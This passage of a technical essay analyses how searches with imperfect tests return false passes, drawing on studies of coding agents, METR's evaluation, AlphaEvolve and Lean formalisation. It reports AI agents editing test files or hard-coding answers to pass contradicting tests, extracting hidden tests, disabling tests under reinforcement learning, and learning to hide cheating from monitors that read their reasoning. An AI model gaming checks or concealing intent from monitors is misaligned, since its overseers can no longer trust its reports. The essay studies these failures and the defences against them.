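- **A way out:** When agents could end the task by flagging it for a person, GPT-5's rate on the conflicting software tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and that of o3, another OpenAI model, from 49% to 12%. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller.

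Language models that read the agents' transcripts caught 86–89% of the cheating on competition problems, but only 42–65% of it on software projects. They missed some cases where the agent justified its code by saying it was needed for compatibility with older versions.

The benchmark's changes broke the test files for some software tasks, and some of these files didn't compile. For this reason, *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study of models trained with rewards for misbehaviour, left out 54 of 348 software tasks with one altered value and 66 of 348 with a conflicting check. An agent can pass such tasks only by repairing the test file, which breaks the rules but isn't the same as abandoning the specification. The published rates for software tasks are therefore less exact than they look.

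### The same problem with 2026 models

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, ran a similar experiment with newer models. They wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with four tests that agreed with the specification and one that contradicted it. Each model made 120 attempts. An attempt counted as cheating if the model edited the test file or wrote a program that passed the contradicting test.

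| Model | Attempts with cheating | Of these, the report clearly explained the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% | 29% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 69% | 36% |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 84% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 0% |

Few of these passes were accidents. In 454 of the 467 attempts with cheating, two AI judges who read the transcripts agreed that the agent had noted the conflict in its reasoning. These agents had identified the right behaviour and departed from it, whereas a blind search mostly returns near misses that happen to pass.

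The instructions were ambiguous, though. They told the agent to follow the specification but also said that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed. When Ozer and Nti added a sentence that gave the specification priority and said that reporting a conflict was acceptable, none of the seven models cheated in 280 attempts. Much of the cheating on these small tasks was therefore a response to unclear instructions. A clear instruction may not be enough to prevent cheating on large projects, since GPT-5 had one in ImpossibleBench and still cheated on more than half of the software tasks.

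Repeated failure may also matter. For the three cheating models in the original plan (GPT-5.6, Qwen and DeepSeek), telling the agent that it had failed repeatedly raised the rate from 68% to 86%, but Ozer and Nti hadn't planned this comparison. The planned test, which combined repeated failure with a threat of shutdown, was not statistically significant after they corrected for the number of hypotheses.

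### Are stronger models better or worse?

Stroebl and colleagues found that under blind sampling, stronger models usually have a smaller share of false passes. In ImpossibleBench, more capable models generally cheated more. These findings are compatible because a strong model can often solve an ordinary task without a shortcut, but an impossible task can only be passed with one, and a strong model is better at finding it.

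An agent that cheats on most impossible tasks can still return few false passes overall if such tasks are rare. Suppose 2% of a project's tasks have a test that rejects every right answer, and the agent cheats on 76% of them. It solves 80% of the other tasks honestly and fails the remaining 20% without cheating. Out of 1,000 tasks, it returns 784 right answers and about 15 false passes, for a precision of 98%.

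The assumption that the model never cheats on other tasks is generous. Zhong and colleagues read some of the transcripts that their AI monitors had flagged on the original, solvable tasks, and most of those did involve cheating. Results on impossible tasks don't measure how often models cheat on solvable ones.

Ability alone doesn't determine how often a model cheats. In ImpossibleBench, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and less capable Claude Sonnet 3.7. In Ozer and Nti's study, the two Claude 5.5 models never cheated, while other models from the same year cheated in most attempts.

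### Three time horizons from one set of runs

False passes can also make it hard to tell how capable a model is. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had evaluated in the same setup. In some runs, the model extracted information about hidden tests or found hidden code that contained the expected answer.

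| How METR scored the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (the usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

Each method has a problem. Counting the attempts as failures may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating, though any cheating that METR missed would overstate it. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Counting the attempts as successes treats finding the answer as equivalent to doing the work.

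METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was probably not far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI supplied some of those results. It also had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

### Training on whatever passed

An agent that revises its work adapts to the test within one task, and training can carry that adaptation over to later tasks. In a simple version of reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt many tasks, keeps the answers that pass, and trains the model to produce more like them.

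In the earlier task, 1% of answers are right, 6% pass, and only 17% of those that pass are right. If training makes the model produce only its passing answers, in the same proportions as before, every answer passes but still only 17% are right. The other 83% are false passes, up from 5% of all answers before training. The share of right answers has also risen, from 1% to 17%, so training on an imperfect test can produce more right answers and more false passes at the same time.

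The problem gets worse if the model learns a general approach. Suppose the honest approach passes the test 30% of the time, always with a right answer, and a shortcut passes 90% of the time, always with a wrong one. At first the model uses the shortcut once in 1,000 attempts. Each round of training multiplies the odds of using it by 0.9/0.3, or 3.

| Rounds of training | Answers that use the shortcut | Answers that pass | Answers that are right |
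|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 32% | 29% |
| 6 | 42% | 55% | 17% |
| 8 | 87% | 82% | 4% |
| 10 | 98% | 89% | 0.5% |

A developer who watched only the pass rate would see steady improvement. A blind search would have used the shortcut in one of every 1,000 draws, however long it ran.

The example assumes that the honest approach never improves. If training raised its pass rate to 90% as well, the shortcut would no longer have an advantage. The pressure towards shortcuts is therefore strongest on tasks that the model can rarely solve honestly, and on tasks where a faulty test rejects the right answer.

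Researchers have seen this happen in real training. Baker and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Ahmed and colleagues, found that reinforcement learning on coding tasks can lead frontier models to disable tests instead of improving the code. Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models in simple environments with exploitable scores. According to Zhong and colleagues, these models then exploited more complex environments and sometimes altered the code that computed their reward.

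A monitor that affects the reward becomes part of the test. Ozer and Nti cite Baker and colleagues' finding that models learned to hide their cheating from monitors that read their reasoning. METR credits OpenAI for not training on the model's reasoning in this way, because such training could teach a model to conceal its intentions.

### Loopholes in a mathematical score

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses a score to guide its search for mathematical objects. A language model writes programs, an evaluator runs and scores each one, and the model uses the better ones as starting points for the next round. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried the system on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known solutions to most of them and improved on several.

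They also observed a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited a fault in the problem's setup instead of finding a genuine solution. One such fault was a "leaky verifier" that checked a condition only approximately. For example, a function may have to be positive everywhere, but a program can evaluate it only at a finite number of points.

Suppose the checker evaluates a function only at x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function 1 − 1.5 sin²(10πx) equals 1 at every one of these points and −0.5 halfway between them. A random function is unlikely to dip below zero only between the checked points. But if dipping below zero improves the score, a search that keeps the higher-scoring programs will tend to move the dips there. A finer grid only narrows the gaps, so the evaluator needs a mathematical argument that covers the points in between.

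Some problems have an exact score. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), a later study with AlphaEvolve, illustrates the method with circles in a square, where a program can use the positions of the centres to calculate the largest radius that fits. Mathematicians still have to design scores that reflect the mathematics they care about. Even an exact score can reward the wrong thing, and Georgiev and colleagues mention searches that tended towards trivial solutions.

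### A valid proof of the wrong statement

A proof checker such as Lean closes gaps like these, but it can't tell whether somebody translated the problem into Lean correctly.

A small difference in convention can make an impossible problem easy. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0. A statement that asks for two different natural numbers whose difference is 0 is therefore easy to prove, since 2 − 5 = 0 in Lean. In ordinary arithmetic, no such numbers exist.

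*Formal Conjectures* (2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities, describes a public collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, of which 1,642 are open problems. Contributors have corrected 291 statements that didn't match the intended mathematics. A mismatch can come from an error in the translation, a condition the original text left unstated, or an error in the original text itself. When mathematicians tried to formalise Erdős Problem 978, a question posed by Paul Erdős, they found that the published wording needed several extra conditions.

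The project runs automated provers on its statements to find such mistakes, and reports that inspecting their proofs and disproofs mainly reveals faulty statements. The formula for precision explains why. Suppose 30 out of 1,000 open problems have formal versions weaker than intended, and a prover solves half of these but only 1% of the rest. It returns 15 proofs of weakened statements and about 10 of the intended ones, so 61% of its proofs are for the wrong problem, even though all of them are valid.

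The assumed 3% is realistic, at least for problems that aren't open. In an audit of 100 such statements, 14 differed from the intended mathematics. Seven of these were still valid problems of at least equal difficulty, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended. Most translation errors therefore do little harm or waste the prover's time, but a prover is most likely to solve the few problems that an error has made easier.

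A well-known proof shows how close a system can come to passing the test without proving what was meant. In November 2025, Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved Erdős Problem 124 in Lean. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, an online discussion started by Nguyễn (2025), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked for someone to confirm the formal statement before people got too excited. The statement did contain an unintended extra assumption, but according to Formal Conjectures, Aristotle's proof never used it.

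The other case is Erdős Problem 728. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) recounts that Kevin Barreto announced a proof by Aristotle on 4 January 2026, but the wording on the problem's website was too vague to make clear what Erdős had meant. Aristotle produced a new proof two days later, after further work with GPT-5.2 Pro, and the write-up treats the problem as fully resolved. The checker worked correctly both times, and the uncertainty was about which question the proof should answer.

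An agent that writes both the statement and the proof can also pass by making the statement easier when the proof fails. *AIProver* (2026), which describes a system for translating research mathematics into Lean, tells its agent not to do this and warns that the resulting error is "harder to see" than a failed proof. Formal Conjectures also uses separate tools to catch proofs that change what the statement means by altering their surroundings.

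Without a checker, invalid arguments are a problem too. Google DeepMind used AI to screen 700 of Erdős's open problems, with experts judging the results. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports 13 problems as addressed, five with seemingly new solutions and eight that had been solved in earlier publications. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that only 6.5% of 200 graded solutions were "meaningfully correct" and says that a complete Lean proof closes this gap. Such a proof does rule out invalid arguments, but it can still answer a misread question.

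A statement is harder to exploit when people have checked it before the search starts. Formal Conjectures reports that formal proofs of its existing statements confirmed a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. Of the 100 open problems that the project had set aside for comparing systems, 13 later received formal proofs. The researchers still inspect every claimed solution of an open problem by hand, because a proof can reveal that the statement was wrong.

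## How can a search be made to end at the intended answer?

The strength a test needs depends on how often the generator is right. Let r be the precision the searcher wants. Requiring tp / (tp + f(1 − p)) to be at least r and solving for the false-pass rate gives

f ≤ tp(1 − r) / (r(1 − p)).

With p = 0.01, t = 1 and r = 0.95, the limit is about 0.053%, so the test can pass at most about one of every 1,900 wrong candidates.

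| Candidates that are right (p) | Wrong candidates the test may pass for 95% precision | For 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 19 | 1 in 99 |
| 10% | 1 in 171 | 1 in 891 |
| 1% | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 9,800 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 19,000 | 1 in 99,000 |

These limits assume that the test accepts every right answer. If it rejects half of them, each limit is half as large.

To be 95% sure that the test's false-pass rate is below 1 in 1,900, the searcher has to run it on about 5,600 candidates known to be wrong and see none of them pass. She has to repeat this measurement whenever she changes the generator.

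A better generator or a better search order raises p and makes the limit easier to meet. A quantilizer caps how much selection can raise the probability of a bad candidate. The other remedies mostly change the test or what the searcher does with its result.

### More tests

If the tests' errors are independent, their false-pass rates multiply. Three tests that each pass 5% of wrong candidates would together pass one in 8,000, which is low enough for 99% precision at p = 0.1 and 95% at p = 0.01. But if one wrong candidate in 100 is a near miss that passes all three tests, the combined rate can't fall below 1%. At p = 0.01, precision then can't exceed about 50%, however many tests of the same kind the searcher adds.

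Coding agents now write many of their own tests. In *SWEPATCHTEST*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how well such tests separate correct patches from incorrect ones. They collected 82,579 patches for 619 software issues, with an average of 45 correct and 89 incorrect patches per issue, and labelled each patch by running the official tests. Agents then wrote tests from each issue's description without seeing the patches, and the researchers ran these tests on all the patches.

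| Model that wrote the tests | Wrong patches rejected | Right patches accepted | Issues with no mistakes | Precision if half the patches are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% | 81% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% | 83% |
| Kimi K3 | 80.2% | 40.6% | 6.0% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.1% | 76.5% | 5.5% | 75% |

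An issue counted as having no mistakes only if the tests failed on the faulty program, passed on the developers' fix, and gave the right verdict on every collected patch. GPT-5.6 Sol led the two Claude models below it on this measure, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The last column is a rough estimate, made by applying the precision formula to the average rates. It may be somewhat too low, because runs with no clear verdict count as passes for wrong patches and as rejections for right ones. Even so, these tests fall far short of 95% precision, which requires accepting right patches 19 times as often as wrong ones when half the patches are right. The best tests here accepted right patches less than five times as often as wrong ones.

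These issues were unusually hard because Lu and colleagues had removed any that a panel of agents could reliably reproduce with a test. Generated tests may do better on ordinary issues.

The same test can accept a wrong answer and reject a right one. One issue concerned the web server Caddy, which wouldn't start if a setting listed more than one network address. GPT-5.6 Sol's test failed on the faulty program and passed on the developers' fix, as it should. But it didn't check the order of the addresses, as the official tests do, so it accepted a patch labelled wrong. It also required an error message when the setting was empty, which the official tests don't, so it rejected a patch labelled right. The issue's description mentions neither behaviour, so it is debatable whether the label or the test was wrong about the first patch.

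Agents can learn to write better tests. Lu and colleagues trained a small model on examples of test-writing. When they chose examples only by whether the tests passed on the developers' fix, the model's tests rejected 59% of wrong patches and accepted 44% of right ones. When they also chose examples by how well the tests separated right patches from wrong ones, those figures rose to 64% and 50%. The model had not simply become stricter, because its tests also accepted more of the right patches.

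### Keeping the test out of the searcher's hands

An agent that writes both a patch and its test can make the same mistake in each. If it forgets that a list may be empty, the patch won't handle an empty list and the test won't check for one.

*EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses separate agents to write the test and the patch. The first agent reads the issue and the faulty program and writes a test. A control program keeps the first valid test that fails on the faulty program, and nobody can change it after that. The second agent writes a patch, sees the test result, and revises the patch up to five times. The search stops when the patch passes, but if the second agent thinks the test is wrong, it may submit a patch that fails.

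| Agent that wrote the tests | Agent that wrote the patches | Issues resolved on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| None | Qwen | 61.2% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Qwen | 65.3% |
| None | Qwen, trained for repair | 68.3% |
| Qwen, trained to write tests | Qwen, trained for repair | 72.6% |

Tests from the untrained Qwen model were worse than no tests. Only 22% of them failed on the faulty program and passed on the developers' fix, so the second agent often revised its patch to satisfy a bad test. Training raised this figure to 62%, and the tests then helped. Part of the gain from 68.3% to 72.6% may come from the extra computation used to write tests and revise patches, which the comparison doesn't control for.

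Freezing a test prevents the searcher from weakening it, but the searcher still adapts to its results. In their audit of program-repair research, Wu and colleagues distinguish checks that guide a search from checks held back until the searcher has chosen an answer. A check stays separate from the search only if the searcher sees neither its contents nor its results before choosing.

In the earlier search with p = 0.01 and f = 0.05, 17% of the returned answers are right, or about 168 out of 1,000. Suppose a second check, which the searcher hasn't seen, accepts every right answer and an independent 5% of wrong ones. It passes the 168 right answers and about 42 of the 832 wrong ones, so precision rises to 80%. The other 790 searches end without an answer.

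After a rejection, precision stays at 80% if the searcher draws again at random and doesn't use what the rejection told her. If she uses it to revise her answer, the second check becomes part of the test that guides the search, and she needs a new check for the final decision.

Holding some tests back until the search has chosen a candidate also makes each of those tests more informative, because checking that one candidate takes less than a fifth as many random tests as choosing among a million candidates.

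Secrecy alone doesn't make a check independent, though. If the model that wrote a patch also wrote the hidden test, both may rest on the same misreading of the issue. If the developers wrote the test, it may have been in the model's training data. In the older repair experiments on php, the patched interpreter helped to run the tests used to judge it. Wu and colleagues propose recording five things about every verdict on a patch: where the tests came from and who saw them, which behaviours they cover, what determines the expected results, whether the tests ran properly, and how people settled doubtful cases.

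Comparing a patch with the developers' own fix isn't a safe substitute. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which 45 of 177 patches judged correct were written differently from the developers' versions. Wu and colleagues' five-part record describes evidence but doesn't produce a score. They have not yet measured whether different people would fill in the record the same way, or whether it saves reviewers any work.

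### More judges

Taking a majority vote among several AI judges can make precision worse. Iyengar explains why with a simple model in which each candidate, right or wrong, has its own chance q of convincing a randomly chosen judge. A majority of many judges will almost always accept a candidate with q above one half and reject one with q below it. Voting therefore removes the randomness from the verdicts but keeps any mistake that most judges share.

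Let T₁ be the share of right answers that one judge accepts, and F₁ the share of wrong ones. Let Tₖ and Fₖ be the same shares for a majority of k judges. Precision depends on the ratio of F to T, so going from one judge to k lowers it exactly when

Fₖ/F₁ > Tₖ/T₁.

In Iyengar's example, adding judges to a majority vote lowers precision, the share of accepted answers that are right. Of the candidates, 40% are right, and 90% of these convince every judge while the other 10% convince none. Among the wrong candidates, 60% fool a judge three times in four, and the rest fool one only once in 20. A single judge accepts 47% of wrong answers, and precision is 56%. Precision falls to 51% with nine judges and to 50% with a very large number, because the majority then accepts all of the more convincing wrong answers and no additional right ones.

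A majority vote can also raise precision. If every right answer instead convinces a judge 60% of the time, a large majority vote accepts all the right answers, while a single judge accepts 60% of them. The vote still accepts more wrong answers, but precision rises from 46% to 53%.

If all nine judges must agree, precision in the first case rises to 93%, because a right answer with q = 1 never loses a vote, while a convincing wrong answer seldom gets all nine. In the second case precision drops to 13%, because a right answer has only a 1% chance of getting all nine votes. So the best voting rule depends on how much the judges disagree about right answers as well as wrong ones.

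Iyengar found both patterns in real verdicts from eight AI judges.

| Change from one judge to a majority of nine calls | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong answers | Up 5% | Down 25% |
| Acceptance of right answers | Up 3% | Up 7% |
| Share of problems where precision falls or rises | Falls on 61% | Rises on 86% |
| Effect on success with 64 answers to choose from | Almost none | Up 4.8 points |

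A third of the 11,015 wrong MATH-500 answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. If the judges had made independent mistakes at the average rate, only about 15% would have been. Nine calls cost nine times as much as one and barely helped on this set, though they did help on GPQA. A searcher can find out whether extra calls help in her case by collecting several verdicts on each of a small set of answers that she has already marked.

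### Scoring unusual answers with suspicion

A pessimistic search allows for the unreliability of scores on unusual answers. It subtracts a penalty for uncertainty and picks the answer with the highest adjusted score,

adjusted score = score − λ × uncertainty,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This resembles the Bayesian correction for candidates whose scores differ in reliability, except that the searcher doesn't know the reliability and has to estimate it.

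Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, estimate the uncertainty with a second, smaller network. They have the generator write typical answers and train this network to reproduce what the reward model computes internally when it processes them. The network's predictions are close for new answers that resemble the typical ones but tend to be far off for unusual answers, so the size of the error serves as the measure of uncertainty. Reinforcement learning researchers use the same kind of error to encourage an agent to explore, so Yu and colleagues call their reversed version "caution".

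They tested it with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, sampling up to 512 answers per question. The table shows accuracy at the number of samples where it was highest, then at 512.

| Rule for choosing the answer | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reward score | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 17.3%, then 1.7% |
| Highest score after the penalty | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 18.5%, then 11.0% |
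| Lowest penalty, ignoring the score | 81.3%, then 80.3% | 13.6%, then 11.9% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

The penalty greatly reduced the damage from drawing too many answers, even though the researchers had trained the second network only on GSM8K. But on two of the three sets, ignoring the reward score and choosing the most typical answer worked best, so we may learn more from these results about a poor reward model than about how to combine a penalty with a good one. Yu and colleagues also prove that their method beats ordinary best-of-N in a simplified setting with linear rewards, under assumptions they call somewhat strong.

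Pessimism can make a search reject good answers because they are unusual. Suppose an ordinary answer scores 2 with an uncertainty of 0.5, and an unusual one scores 4 with an uncertainty of 3. With λ = 1, the adjusted scores are 1.5 and 1, so the search returns the ordinary answer even if the unusual one is twice as good. With λ = 0.5, it returns the unusual one.

Yu and colleagues argue that an earlier method, from Huang and colleagues' *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), is too conservative in practice. The method keeps the whole distribution of selected answers close to the generator's own and has strong theoretical guarantees. But Yu and colleagues say it penalises all unusual answers equally, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them, and so misses some that are really better.

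Caution is more selective because it gives each answer its own penalty, but its network measures how unfamiliar an answer looks, not whether the score is wrong. A correct proof by a new method would probably look unfamiliar too. Pessimism therefore suits tasks where ordinary answers are often right better than tasks where the generator almost never produces the intended answer.

### Limiting the chance of a false stop

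The precision formula assumes a fixed generator. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2026) gives a stopping rule that works even if the generator learns from every verdict. The rule requires a fast test that scores each candidate and a trusted check that is too slow to use during the search.

The searcher first records complete runs and uses the trusted check to label each round's candidate as right or wrong. In a new run, she compares each candidate's score, and optionally a few of the scores before it, with those of wrong candidates from the same round of the recorded runs. A score of 90 may be good evidence that a candidate is right in round 2 but poor evidence in round 25, after the generator has learned what scores well on the test.

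She turns the comparison into an *e-value*, a number that measures evidence and averages at most 1 when the candidate is wrong. Let L be an estimate of how many times more common a score is among right candidates than among wrong ones in that round. With n wrong candidates from past runs,

e-value = (n + 1) × L(new) / (L(new) + sum of L over the n past candidates).

We can think of this as a bet. Somebody shuffles the new candidate in with the n old ones, and a gambler who sees only the scores spreads £1 over the n + 1 positions, putting more on those whose scores look right. The bet pays n + 1 times the stake on the new candidate's position. If the new candidate is also wrong, it is no easier to pick out than the others, so the gambler gets back at most £1 on average.

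The searcher then chooses α, the chance of a false stop she will allow, and divides it among the rounds. With α = 10% and 30 equal shares, each round gets a third of 1%. In the simplest version of the rule, she stops at the first candidate whose e-value is at least 1 divided by the round's share, which is 300 here. A wrong candidate's e-value is never negative and averages at most 1, so its chance of reaching 300 in any one round is at most 1 in 300. Over 30 rounds, the chance of a false stop is at most 10%.

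The addition doesn't require the rounds to be independent, so the generator can adapt. Hegazy and colleagues use a refined version that lowers the threshold for accepting an answer when several candidates have strong evidence. It can also return a set of answers while limiting the expected share that are wrong.

Suppose the searcher has 999 past wrong candidates for round 4, whose L values average 1, and stops when a candidate's e-value reaches 300. A new candidate with L = 100 has an e-value of 91, so the search continues, while one with L = 500 has an e-value of 334, which ends it. With n past wrong candidates, the e-value can never exceed n + 1, so if the searcher had only 199, no candidate could reach 300.

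Hegazy and colleagues use a second set of labelled runs to find out how far they can safely relax the rule. With 100 such runs and a limit of 5%, at most four may end at a false pass, because the method allows for the possibility that the new run will also end at one.

Lowering the bar doesn't always lead to more mistakes. A low bar may stop a run at a right answer in round 3, when a higher one would have let it continue to a false pass in round 10. Standard methods for adjusting the bar assume that the error only rises as the bar is lowered, so Hegazy and colleagues developed a method without this assumption. It picks the lowest bar that would still be acceptable whatever happened in the new run. If there is none, the search accepts no answer.

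In a simulation, the test's extra reward moved gradually from the right target to a neighbouring one over 50 rounds, so high scores became less and less trustworthy. With a permitted error of 10%, the average error when the search stopped was 8.2%.

They also tried the rule on protein design, where the task is to build a supporting structure around a fixed fragment of a protein. In each of 30 rounds, a generator proposed eight structures, four of them new and four continuing from a half-finished version of the last winner. ESMFold, a fast model, scored them, and AlphaFold 3, a slower and more trusted model, served as the check. With two different generators, the share of wrong designs rose as the researchers raised the permitted error from 5% to 20%, but it was similar for targets of 1, 5 and 10 designs. The search also returned more designs when the permitted error or the target was higher.

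AlphaFold 3 only predicts how a protein will fold, so the rule controls disagreement with AlphaFold 3, not failure in a laboratory. The labels also take a lot of computation, since 300 runs of 30 rounds required 9,000 AlphaFold 3 checks for each generator.

The guarantee requires the new run to come from the same source as the old ones. The generator may adapt during a run as long as it adapted the same way in past runs. If a developer replaces the generator, trains it on the accepted answers or gives it a different kind of task, the old labels may no longer apply. The protein experiment met this condition by design, because all 300 runs used the same ten fragments with supporting parts of different lengths. Hegazy and colleagues list the condition as a limitation and leave open how to extend the guarantee to changing conditions.

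The rule limits the share of all runs that end at a wrong answer, and a run that returns nothing counts as having no error, so precision can still be low. If 5% of all runs end at a false pass and only 20% return anything, a quarter of the returned answers are wrong. The searcher has to know how often runs return an answer before she can say how far to trust one.

### Returning nothing

Every remedy so far makes some searches end without an answer. A search that never returns an answer has no false passes, so an error rate means little unless it is reported with the share of tasks that got an answer.

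Whether abstaining is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. By the earlier threshold of c/(1 + c), requiring 95% makes sense when a wrong answer does about 19 times as much harm as a right one does good.

Counting an abstention as a failure can make a useful filter look bad. Iyengar counts abstentions this way for the AI judge that reduced a repair agent's success rate from 32.5% to 25.1% when the agent had one attempt per fault. Without the judge, the agent submitted wrong patches for the other 67.5% of faults. Suppose the judge stopped half of those. The agent would then submit 7.4 fewer right patches and about 34 fewer wrong ones per 100 faults, so the judge would be worth using if a wrong patch does more than about 22% as much harm as a right one does good.

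False rejections do more harm when they fall on the same tasks. Suppose 30% of an agent's patches are right, it has ten attempts at each task, and its tests never pass a wrong patch but reject half of the right ones. If each right patch has a 50% chance of being rejected, the agent still succeeds on 80% of tasks. If the tests instead reject every right patch on half the tasks and none on the rest, it succeeds on only 49%, and more attempts can't raise that above 50%. If the tests also pass a wrong patch even occasionally, a long search on the tasks where every right patch is rejected will eventually end at a wrong one.

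The Caddy test that required an unnecessary error message is of this kind, because it rejects every patch that handles an empty setting differently. On the issues that Lu and colleagues took from DeepSWE, one of their three sources, GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected 97% of wrong patches but accepted only 34% of right ones. A searcher who sees only a long run of failures can't tell whether the task is too hard or the test is wrong.

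Allowing a third verdict besides right and wrong can help. Wu and colleagues recommend keeping uncertain cases as a separate category. Similarly, an agent that can flag a suspect test for a person doesn't have to force a pass, and this option sharply reduced GPT-5's cheating in ImpossibleBench. However, someone has to spend time reviewing the flagged cases, including those where the test was right and the agent was wrong.
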